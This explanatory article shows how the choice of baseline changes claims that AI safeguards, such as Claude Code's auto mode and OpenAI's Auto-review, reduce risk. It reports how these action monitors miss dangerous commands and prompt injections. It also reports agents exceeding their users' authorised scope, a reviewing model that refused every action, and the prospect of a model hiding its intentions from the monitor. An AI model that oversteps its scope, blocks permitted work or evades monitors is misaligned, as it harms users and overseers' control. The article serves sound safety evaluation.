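# Choosing the baseline when claiming that an AI safeguard reduces risk

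## What a baseline is and how it changes a claim about risk

A baseline is the situation that an assessor compares a safeguard against to say how much the safeguard changes the risk. Safeguards on AI systems include programs that block dangerous commands from a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) and training that teaches a chatbot to refuse requests for help with making weapons. Hospitals and carmakers face the same kind of comparison when software reads mammograms or drives cars.

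The claim "this safeguard reduces risk" is incomplete until the speaker names the comparison. Suppose a company replaces the employee who approves its coding agent's actions with an automatic check. The same check, with the same test results, probably reduces risk if the employee used to click "approve" without reading, but may well increase it if the employee used to read every line.

### Four baselines

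Claims about AI safeguards mostly rest on one of four baselines. The first is having no check, so that every action goes ahead. This baseline is the easiest to measure because a tester only has to count the dangerous actions in a test set. A developer who reports only a catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a check stops, is using this baseline, even without saying so.

Existing practice is the checking people do today. Where requests arrive all day and nearly all of them are harmless, it often amounts to rubber-stamping, in which people approve requests out of habit without examining them. A careful expert knows the system and has time to read, but still makes a mistake now and then. The ideal reviewer has full attention and all the relevant information, and marks the upper limit of what checking could achieve. Such a reviewer may exist only in a model, or a panel of specialists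 with unlimited time may stand in for one.

Existing practice is hard to pin down because what people do can differ greatly from what a policy describes. A company's policy may require a qualified engineer to review every action before it runs. An assessor who relies on the policy will compare the safeguard with a careful expert, but watching the engineers late on a Friday may show that they approve actions out of habit.

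Economists who analyse regulation face this problem when firms don't comply with existing rules. *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024), says that the baseline usually assumes full compliance. Where monitoring or inspections give evidence that firms break the rules, analysts may use a "current practice" baseline built from actual compliance rates. The choice matters most for a new rule meant to improve compliance, because a baseline that already assumes full compliance makes the rule appear to do almost nothing.

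An analyst who allows for lapses in the old practice should also allow for them in the new one. EPA describes a series of increasingly strict emission rules in which analysts each time assume poor compliance before the rule and perfect compliance after it. They then count part of the same improvement under each rule, so the total benefit is too high. EPA guarded against this mistake in its analysis of a 2008 rule on lead paint in renovation work. It assumed that only 75% of the work would comply, because construction firms had a similar record with earlier health and safety rules. A vendor makes the mistake when it compares tired human reviewers with a safeguard that nobody ever misconfigures or switches off.

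### With and without, as opposed to before and after

Once a safeguard is running, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. That unobserved course of events is the counterfactual, and an assessor has to estimate it. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a handbook for people who assess development programmes, gives the effect of a programme as

α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

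where Y is the outcome of interest, P = 1 means that the programme is in place and P = 0 that it is not. Both terms refer to the same people at the same time. Only the first is open to measurement, and the second is the counterfactual.

Last year's outcome is an easy but unreliable substitute for the missing term, because other conditions can change between the two years. The handbook calls such a substitute a "counterfeit" counterfactual and gives the example of an imaginary scheme of small loans that let farmers buy fertiliser. Rice yields were 1,000 kilograms per hectare before the scheme and 1,100 a year later, so a before-and-after comparison puts the effect at 100 kilograms. But the true effect is larger than 100 if a drought struck in the second year, because yields without the loans would have dropped below 1,000, and smaller if the weather improved.

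People who stayed out of a programme are also an unreliable baseline for people who joined it, because the two groups may have differed from the start. The teams that switch on a new safeguard first may well be the ones that were already careful, and they would have had fewer incidents even without it. Statisticians call this selection bias.

The choice of baseline can change both the size and the direction of an estimated effect. *Counterfactual Impact Evaluation* (Caliendo, 2018) shows this with invented figures for teaching. Employment among people in a training programme rises from 60% to 75%, while employment in a comparison group rises from 74% to 78%. Comparing the trainees before and after the programme suggests a gain of 15 percentage points. Comparing the two groups afterwards makes the programme look harmful, by 3 points. If the trainees would have gained the same 4 points as the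 comparison group without the programme, its effect is a gain of 11 points.

The World Bank handbook gives a similar example in which a decision depends on the baseline. An imaginary government will extend a health insurance subsidy nationwide only if the subsidy cuts poor households' yearly health spending by at least $9 a person. Spending among households that enrolled fell from $14.40 to $7.80, a cut of about $6.60, which fails the test. Compared with the $21.80 spent by households that did not enroll, the cut is about $14, which passes easily. A statistical adjustment for household characteristics shrinks that cut to $9.40, which passes narrowly. All three estimates use data from the same survey, but neither kind of comparison is sound, whether with the households' own earlier spending or with households that did not enroll. The handbook ranks a lottery for deciding who gets the programme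 as the strongest method, and a software company that can switch a feature on for randomly chosen users is well placed to run one.

Official regulatory analysis uses the same principle. EPA defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would develop without the proposed regulation, and its guidelines explicitly distinguish this from the state of the world before the regulation. The baseline therefore has to include changes in prices, technology and habits that would have happened anyway. If firms would have adopted a cheaper technology without the rule, for instance, the savings don't count as a benefit of the rule. The law on oil spills and toxic releases is similar. *Baseline* (2003), a presentation on natural resource damage, describes the standard for restoration as the condition that a river or marsh would be in today if the release had not happened, which can differ from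 its condition on the day before the release.

Circular A-4, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), guides such analyses across US federal agencies. OMB issued it in 2003 and rewrote it in November 2023. Executive Order 14192, published in February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. OMB did so that month, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The with-and-without rule applies under either version. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), which concerns oil and gas sites, still has a section on the baseline in its opening chapter.

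Having a sound rule about baselines does not ensure that analysts follow it well. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, graded the analyses behind 72 federal regulations from 2008 to 2010 on how well they described the likely future without federal action. The average score was 2.4 out of 5. Four analyses scored zero because their baseline was unclear or missing, and another 15 asserted a baseline without evidence. The economist Dale Whittington wrote in his comments on the draft of the 2023 circular that the subject rarely gets the attention it deserves. It would be surprising if companies described baselines better in product announcements than trained analysts do with a written rule to follow.

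### The arithmetic of harm

Four quantities determine how much harm to expect from a stream of actions:

expected harm = number of actions × share that are dangerous × miss rate × loss per miss

The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that get past the check, or one minus the catch rate. The residual risk is the expected harm that the formula gives for a system with its safeguard in place. An assessor calculates the expected harm for the baseline and for the system with the safeguard, and can then compare the two by subtraction or division.

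absolute risk reduction = baseline harm − harm with the safeguard

relative risk reduction = (baseline harm − harm with the safeguard) ÷ baseline harm

An invented example shows how the choice of baseline affects both. A coding agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 (1%) are dangerous. Each dangerous action that gets through causes one unit of harm. The safeguard stops 850 of the dangerous actions and misses 150.

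| Baseline | Dangerous actions stopped | Harms under the baseline | Change with the safeguard (150 harms) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 1,000 | 850 fewer | down 85% |
| Habitual approval | 150 | 850 | 700 fewer | down 82% |
| Careful expert | 900 | 100 | 50 more | up 50% |
| Ideal reviewer | 1,000 | 0 | 150 more | undefined |

A company could truthfully advertise that its product cuts harm by 85%, and a critic using a different baseline could truthfully reply that it increases harm by 50%. If the baseline is the ideal reviewer, the percentage change is undefined because the baseline harm is zero, so the result can only be given as a difference of 150 harms.

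Habitual approval and no check give almost the same percentage here because people who approve by habit stop only 150 of 1,000 dangerous actions. If they stopped 500, the safeguard's relative reduction would drop to 70%, and if they stopped 850, it would be zero. The claim therefore depends on how many dangerous actions people stop, which the safeguard's maker may never have measured.

The approval rate is easy to count in a coding agent's logs, but it is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch dangerous actions. An ideal reviewer who refuses only the 1,000 dangerous actions approves 99% of the requests. The habitual approvers, if they also approve every safe action, approve 99.85%. When danger is rare, good and bad reviewers both approve nearly all requests. To tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous, for example by planting some and counting how many the reviewers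 stop.

If dangerous actions are rarer still, at only 10 of the 100,000, the safeguard lowers the expected number of harms from 8.5 under habitual approval to 1.5. The relative reduction is still 82%, but the absolute reduction falls from 700 harms to 7. Whether preventing 7 harms justifies the expense depends on the loss per miss, which the percentage doesn't show.

Partial use also changes the result. Suppose that people switch the safeguard off for a fifth of the actions and go back to habitual approval for those. The safeguard then stops 680 of the 800 dangerous actions that pass through it, and people stop 30 of the other 200. The remaining 290 get through, so harm falls by 66% compared with habitual approval throughout, rather than by the 82% achieved when the safeguard is always on. The World Bank handbook calls an average over everybody to whom a programme was available the "intention-to-treat"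 estimate, and an average over those who took it up "treatment-on-the-treated". A buyer who is about to install the safeguard across a company needs the intention-to-treat estimate, which here is 66%. That figure is still too high if people tend to switch the safeguard off for the riskiest jobs.

The formula leaves out a check's drawbacks. An expert who reads everything takes time, and a strict filter stops safe actions along with dangerous ones. Even a perfectly chosen baseline is of little use if the analyst counts only the benefits or only the costs. EPA asks its analysts to put equal effort into both, and to describe in words whatever they cannot quantify. A White House memo, however, now lists benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025)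 objects that this lets costly deregulation through.

### When the safeguard changes how much people do

So far we have assumed that the number of actions is the same with and without the safeguard. In practice, a safeguard that saves people time is likely to lead to more actions, since an agent that no longer waits for a person's approval can work all night.

In the example, the miss rate is 0.85 under habitual approval and 0.15 with the safeguard, so the safeguard lowers harm per action by a factor of 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. If the safeguard leads people to run more than about 5.7 times as many actions as before, total harm rises. If they run 600,000 actions instead of 100,000, 6,000 are dangerous and the safeguard misses 900 of them, compared with 850 missed under habitual approval. Total harm is higher even though harm per thousand actions has dropped from 8.5 to 1.5.

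The same threshold applies to any combination of the other factors. People who trust the safeguard may give the agent riskier work, and tripling the number of actions while doubling the share that are dangerous would be enough to pass the threshold. The loss per miss can also grow if the safeguard catches common small errors but misses the rare one that deletes a customer database. If the baseline is a careful expert, whose miss rate is 0.10, the number of actions would have to fall by a third for total harm to stay level.

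Regulators have seen this effect with cars. Stricter emission standards can lead to vehicles that use less fuel, which makes each mile cheaper, so people drive more. The EPA instructs its analysts to count the effect of the extra miles on road safety and congestion, or at least to describe it. Analysts should treat a coding agent's extra actions the same way. Like the extra miles, those actions also bring benefits, and a company may reasonably accept 50 more harms in exchange for six times the work. People outside the company who suffer those harms without benefiting from the work may disagree.

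An increase in volume counts against the safeguard only if the safeguard caused it. Suppose the company would have gone from 100,000 actions to 600,000 anyway, because the agent had become cheaper and better. A before-and-after comparison still shows harms rising from 850 to 900, which makes the safeguard look useless. But without the safeguard, habitual approvers would have let through 5,100 of the 6,000 dangerous actions. The safeguard therefore prevented 4,200 harms, again a relative reduction of 82%. The logs would be the same whether or not the safeguard caused the increase, so an assessor has to estimate how much the agent would have done without it, and people can honestly disagree about that estimate.

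### Which decision each baseline answers

Which of the four baselines is correct depends on the decision. No check is the right baseline for deciding whether to add the safeguard to a system that would otherwise run unguarded. Existing practice, as it really happens, is the right one for deciding whether to replace what the staff do now. A careful expert is the right one for deciding whether to spend the money on skilled reviewers instead, or to keep them where a company already has them. Comparing the safeguard with an ideal reviewer shows how much preventable harm is left, which matters to anyone who must argue in a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) that the remaining harm is tolerable.

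An assessor who is unsure which baseline is right can report comparisons against more than one. When the US government repealed a 2015 rule on protected waters in 2019, it was unclear how many states would keep regulating to the old standard, so EPA ran the analysis against several baselines. EPA advises analysts to keep the number of baselines small and never to combine results from different ones. This mistake is easy to make with an AI safeguard. For example, a company might promise that its safeguard will reduce harm by 85% and eliminate the hours its engineers spend on approvals. The 85% is measured against a baseline with no reviewers, but the safeguard can only save those hours if engineers would otherwise be reviewing.

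## Coding agents: an automatic check compared with human approval

Anthropic, an AI company, makes the coding agent Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, shows the user the proposed action in a permission prompt, and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. Developers may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day.

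Users who don't want the approval prompts can start Claude Code in bypassPermissions mode, which runs almost every action immediately. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Permission modes*, users should choose this mode only in isolated environments, such as a container with no internet access, where the agent can't damage the rest of the computer.

In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The baseline for auto mode is no check for someone who used to run bypassPermissions, and for someone who used Manual mode it is whatever attention that person gave to the approval prompts.

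### How auto mode checks an action

Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can go ahead without this check when it reads files, searches, takes other actions that can't change anything, or takes actions that match narrow rules the user has written. It can also edit files inside the project folder without the check, since the user can inspect and undo those edits through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

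The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of real dangerous actions that were missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

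Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve something. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker may have planted instructions there. The classifier can therefore lack facts that a person at the keyboard would have. If the agent looks up a list of running jobs and then tries to cancel one, the classifier's input may not show whose job it is.

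After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### March 2026: compared with skipping the prompts

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, used skipping all permission checks as its baseline. It said auto mode was less risky than that, but still recommended using it in isolated environments.

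Anthropic reported in its engineering article on the classifier that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, or about 40. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out. The hardest test used 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier missed 9 of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

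Anthropic wrote that whether 17% is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against." It called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permissions and "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. It intended auto mode for people who skip permissions, and for tasks where careful review isn't worth the time.

Because of how Anthropic collected the 52 actions, they can't be used to estimate how often human reviewers catch dangerous actions. Some came from sessions in which an employee refused the action, and the rest from sessions in which the problem was discovered afterwards. Employees caught 100% of the refused actions by definition, so the classifier did worse than the employee on each one it missed. The set also excludes dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody ever noticed. The test therefore compares the classifier with having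 no check.

Anthropic also reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Good and bad reviewers can both approve this often, so Anthropic still had to plant a dangerous request and count the refusals.

### August 2026: compared with the average user

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on August 7 that, beginning a week later, new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode. The new default would reach people who had never chosen to skip the approval prompts, so comparing auto mode with having no check was no longer adequate. Anthropic instead compared it with "an average user clicking through prompts".

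Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

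The table compares auto mode's 116 misses with the misses under four baselines. The two reviewers in the last rows are hypothetical.

| Baseline | Dangerous commands missed | Change with auto mode (116 missed) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,053 | 937 fewer | down 89% |
| The paid testers | 910 | 794 fewer | down 87% |
| A reviewer who catches 89% | 116 | none | none |
| A reviewer who catches 95% | about 53 | about 63 more | up about 120% |

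As in the earlier invented example, changing the baseline from no check to habitual approval hardly affects the result. But someone who catches 95% of dangerous commands would miss more than twice as many by switching to auto mode.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits older research showing that people learn to ignore security warnings. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. But fatigue explains only a small part of the gap between the testers and auto mode, since even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode reduces misses by about 87% relative to fresh testers and 88% relative to tired ones.

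Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both checks stopped 137 commands and that 110 got past both. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have let through 110 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 116 for auto mode alone, so adding the human prompts would have stopped six more.

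People did especially badly on the commands that auto mode missed. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it let through (6 of 116). A better reviewer could catch many more of the commands that auto mode missed. If an expert caught 95% of commands, regardless of whether auto mode caught them, the two checks together would miss about 6. They would miss more if the expert and auto mode tended to make the same mistakes, but at most about 53, the number the expert would miss alone.

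The comparison concerns harm per dangerous command, but auto mode may also change how much work people give the agent. Anthropic reported that adopters on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). At the study's catch rates, dangerous actions would have to increase almost eightfold before auto mode missed more of them in total than the testers did. The 25% increase is far smaller, though pull requests are only a rough guide to how many risky actions an agent takes.

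### Whether the testers resemble real users

The testers were paid to finish a session on a made-up project, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer whose own files are at risk. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and the study had no group working on their own code for comparison.

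Data on real users suggests that existing practice is not much better. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If a quarter of sessions have no check and reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, existing practice stops about 10% overall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports signs of strain in oversight that relies on approving actions one at a time.

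*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but the results give companies reason to doubt that senior engineers who review code carefully will review approval prompts just as carefully.

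People can also catch mistakes outside the approval prompt. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), interviews with developers have identified four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results afterwards. In Anthropic's usage data, which Wu and colleagues cite, experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. A user who approves a bad edit may still notice it later and undo it. The refusal rate at the prompt therefore understates what people catch, although later review can't help with a deleted database or a leaked password.

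The study did not test careful experts, so where they would fall in the table is unknown. A catch rate of 95% seems plausible for the study's commands, because Anthropic chose clearly dangerous ones. Many real commands are harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fell into both groups). Prompts show a command but not its effect on files, so a user who approves a short command to run a script approves everything in the script. An expert would have to open the script to know what it does.

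In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. He points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results against deliberate attacks. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which reduces the harm from each miss, whatever the miss rate.

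Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves, and says in its documentation that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. Reviewing changes personally makes sense for a careful expert, but someone who switches to Manual mode and clicks through the prompts would, at the testers' rate, miss 86% of dangerous commands, compared with 11% in auto mode. Users can also set rules in Claude Code that force a prompt for chosen commands while auto mode handles the rest, which should at least make it easier to read each prompt because there are fewer of them.

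### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, including only those from account holders who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Unrequested harm at level 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a relative reduction of 62%. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

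The comparison avoids the main weakness of the tester study, because these users were doing their own work. But the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and the pipeline may flag a different share of sessions in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would turn up in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look worse. The two rates would be equal if the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic's article does not give the flagging rates.

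Users also chose their own mode at the time, so selection bias could account for some of the difference. Anthropic had told people not to rely on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice did their production work in Manual mode, and mistakes in production were more likely to reach level 7. The manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both checks were equally good. Session length could bias the comparison in the other direction. Agents in auto mode tend to run for longer, so each session has more chances to go wrong, and an equal rate of harm per session would mean a lower rate per action in auto mode.

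The grades add some uncertainty, because a model may misjudge whether a user had asked for an action, and the article does not compare the model's grades with those of human experts. Random errors would tend to make a real difference between the modes harder to detect. Errors would create a false difference only if the model judged the two kinds of session differently, for instance because approvals in the record made an action look more clearly authorised.

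### The extension to other apps

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In the same notice, Anthropic said that the data in the August article is specifically about Claude Code. Outside coding, agents send messages, book travel or handle documents, and the people who approve these actions may know the subject far better than a hired tester knows a made-up codebase. The tester study did not measure these people's catch rate, which is a separate baseline.

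Human approval produced different results in an experiment with people who don't write software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised an agent that took 18 actions over a simulated day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second had a model review the actions automatically, and a third wrote standing rules that allowed an action, forbade it or required a prompt.

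The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points fewer than the group with automatic review. People who approved each action therefore blocked about 5.6 points more than the automatic review did. The margins of error on the two reported gaps are about 12 and 11 points, so the experiment can't establish that people were better. Still, the result is far from Anthropic's 13.6% against 89%.

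Several differences could explain this. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, so they had little time to tire, and they had practised on examples of each kind of action. The model that reviewed the actions was not Claude Code's auto mode. But using the coding study to justify an automatic check for email or shopping assumes that people approve those actions as badly as they approve coding actions, and the best available evidence gives little support for that.

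### Requests that leave the limits unstated

The lowest catch rates for auto mode come from independent tests with deliberately vague requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine software maintenance, such as cleaning up old files or cancelling jobs. Each request stated a clear goal but left unclear which items the agent could touch or how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each with a reference answer. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope.

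The 81% miss rate counts every out-of-scope action that went ahead, even if the classifier never reviewed it. Of the 253 out-of-scope actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Agents often fell back on such edits when the usual command wasn't available. The classifier missed 70% of the 160 actions that reached it, and it also blocked 32% of the permitted actions. A user who wants to know how much harm gets through needs the 81% figure, while an engineer who wants to improve the classifier needs the 70%.

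Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the difference in workload. Anthropic took its 52 actions from real sessions, while the benchmark consists entirely of ambiguous cases. Ji and colleagues do not treat the two results as contradictory, and neither figure can be used in place of the other.

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found why the miss rates are so high. It ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three coding agents in which a model approves actions. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, the equivalent check in OpenAI's Codex missed 78 of 84, and the one in Qwen Code missed 28 of 35.

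Of these 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The reference answer permits only the user's own files, so deleting a colleague's counts as a violation and approving that deletion counts as a miss. The standard is in effect an ideal reviewer who knows the limits the user forgot to mention.

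Even a careful stranger reading the same request couldn't know those limits, but the user who wrote it might, and would then have an advantage over any classifier. Neither research team asked people to review the same actions, so the benchmark can't show whether auto mode does better or worse than human approval. Its 81% isn't comparable with the testers' 86%, because the two figures are based on different actions and different definitions of a miss.

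Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, and submitted the same actions again. The miss rate of Claude Code's classifier fell from 67% to 8%, and its rate of wrongly blocked actions fell from 42% to 2%. The 67% differs from the earlier 13 out of 24 because the classifier doesn't always give the same answer. In three rounds on the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16. When the agents redid the complete tasks with the limits stated, none of the three tried an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. With clear instructions, the baseline without a check is therefore zero on this benchmark, and an automatic check can't lower it.

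The study also reports a low miss rate that means very little. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's classifier model with a stronger one, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but the stronger model had refused every request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 permitted actions from another set of tasks, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

### How the no-check baseline depends on the model

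The agent's own behaviour limits the harm even without a check. A well-trained model may ignore a malicious instruction or stop for confirmation before it deletes anything. The same approval system can therefore prevent many harms with one model and almost none with another.

A test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, shows how large the difference can be. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. The company tested several Claude models in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with and without each program's automatic check.

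| Agent | Successful attacks with no check | Successful attacks with the check | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, auto mode | 0.09% (average) | 0% | 0.09 points | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 19.03% | 5.83% | 13.2 points | 69% |

Auto mode is the better safeguard when judged by relative reduction. But a rate of 0.09% means less than one success in 720 attempts, and a number that small can drop to zero by chance. OpenAI's check, called Auto-review, prevented about 95 successful attacks in 720. A Claude model with auto mode had the lower residual risk, almost entirely because of the model.

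The rates may not carry over to the products people use, although the arithmetic still holds. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and it left out the protections in each company's own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

In another test, Anthropic compared the classifier with an earlier version. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these aren't the miss rates on ordinary work, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weak points. The test measured how much the upgrade helped and did not include human reviewers.

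An academic comparison used a weaker agent than Anthropic's and found a much smaller benefit from auto mode. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, gave agents 682 tasks in which the obvious way to carry out a legitimate request would cause harm. An agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 19.7% of the tasks with no approval system and in 14.8% with auto mode, a relative reduction of 25%. On 102 further tasks, the researchers hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. The agent caused harm in 71.6% of these tasks with no approval system and in 62.7% with auto mode, a relative reduction of 12%.

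These reductions are far below the 89% in Anthropic's tester study, even though all of them use no check as the baseline. One reason is that the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study looked dangerous, whereas many of the commands here look harmless and do their damage through code that the classifier doesn't receive. The units also differ, because Anthropic counted commands and Wu, Chen and colleagues counted tasks that ended in harm. They also ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so their results may not match those of the product that Anthropic ships.

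The no-approval and auto mode runs also used different programs to operate the agent, which may explain some of the difference between them. The agent safely completed 57.4% of tasks without approval and 44.0% with auto mode. If the classifier caused that drop, a user gave up about 13 safely completed tasks in every 100 to avoid about 5 harmful ones.

The choice of model had a larger effect than auto mode. With no approval system, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of the same 682 tasks, compared with 19.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash. If auto mode reduced harm by a quarter in both cases, it would prevent about 13 harmful outcomes per 100 tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 5 with GLM-5.3-Flash. Anyone who reports a reduction relative to no check should therefore name the model and measure again when the model changes.

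The researchers' own approval system, CAPER, provides another baseline. It runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records what the command does, and a model then decides whether to keep the result or undo it. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with CAPER, keeping the same agent and reviewing model, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the main tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden behaviour. In these tests, auto mode reduces harm compared with no check, but a company that could install CAPER instead would accept more harm by choosing auto mode. CAPER can only undo changes inside the sealed copy, so it has to cut off the network while it tests a command.

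### OpenAI's Auto-review and the use of past approvals as a standard

OpenAI built Auto-review to address the same problem. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox, and Auto-review gives that decision to a separate agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found another way to proceed in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. In Manual mode, Codex would have interrupted someone for all 720.

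To measure usability, OpenAI took requests that its users had approved in March 2026 and found that Auto-review would approve 99.1% of them. This measure treats the users' decisions as correct, so a denial by Auto-review lowered the score even if the user had approved something dangerous out of habit.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and that users refuse 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, while approving every safe request. They would approve about 9,986 requests, including 86 dangerous ones. An ideal reviewer would deny those 86 and score 99.1%, the same score as Auto-review. A check that approved everything would score 100%. A check that caught none of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocked 0.9% of the safe ones would also score about 99.1%.

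Trębacz and colleagues argue for replacing human approval partly because users are unreliable judges. They list fatigue and lack of expertise among the reasons why people approve commands without understanding the consequences. The usability score is still a fair measure of how rarely Auto-review disagrees with users, which matters to anyone who wants fewer interruptions, but it can't measure how many of the denials were mistakes.

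OpenAI measured safety separately, using mostly synthetic cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped its authority and 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection. Both catch rates compare Auto-review with having no check at all. OpenAI did not give the same cases to human reviewers, so the results don't establish whether Auto-review catches more than the users it replaces.

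Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or cause damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. To learn whether Auto-review was right to deny 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, OpenAI would need people with time and full information to judge those requests again without seeing the original decisions.

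## Medical devices cleared by comparison with an earlier device

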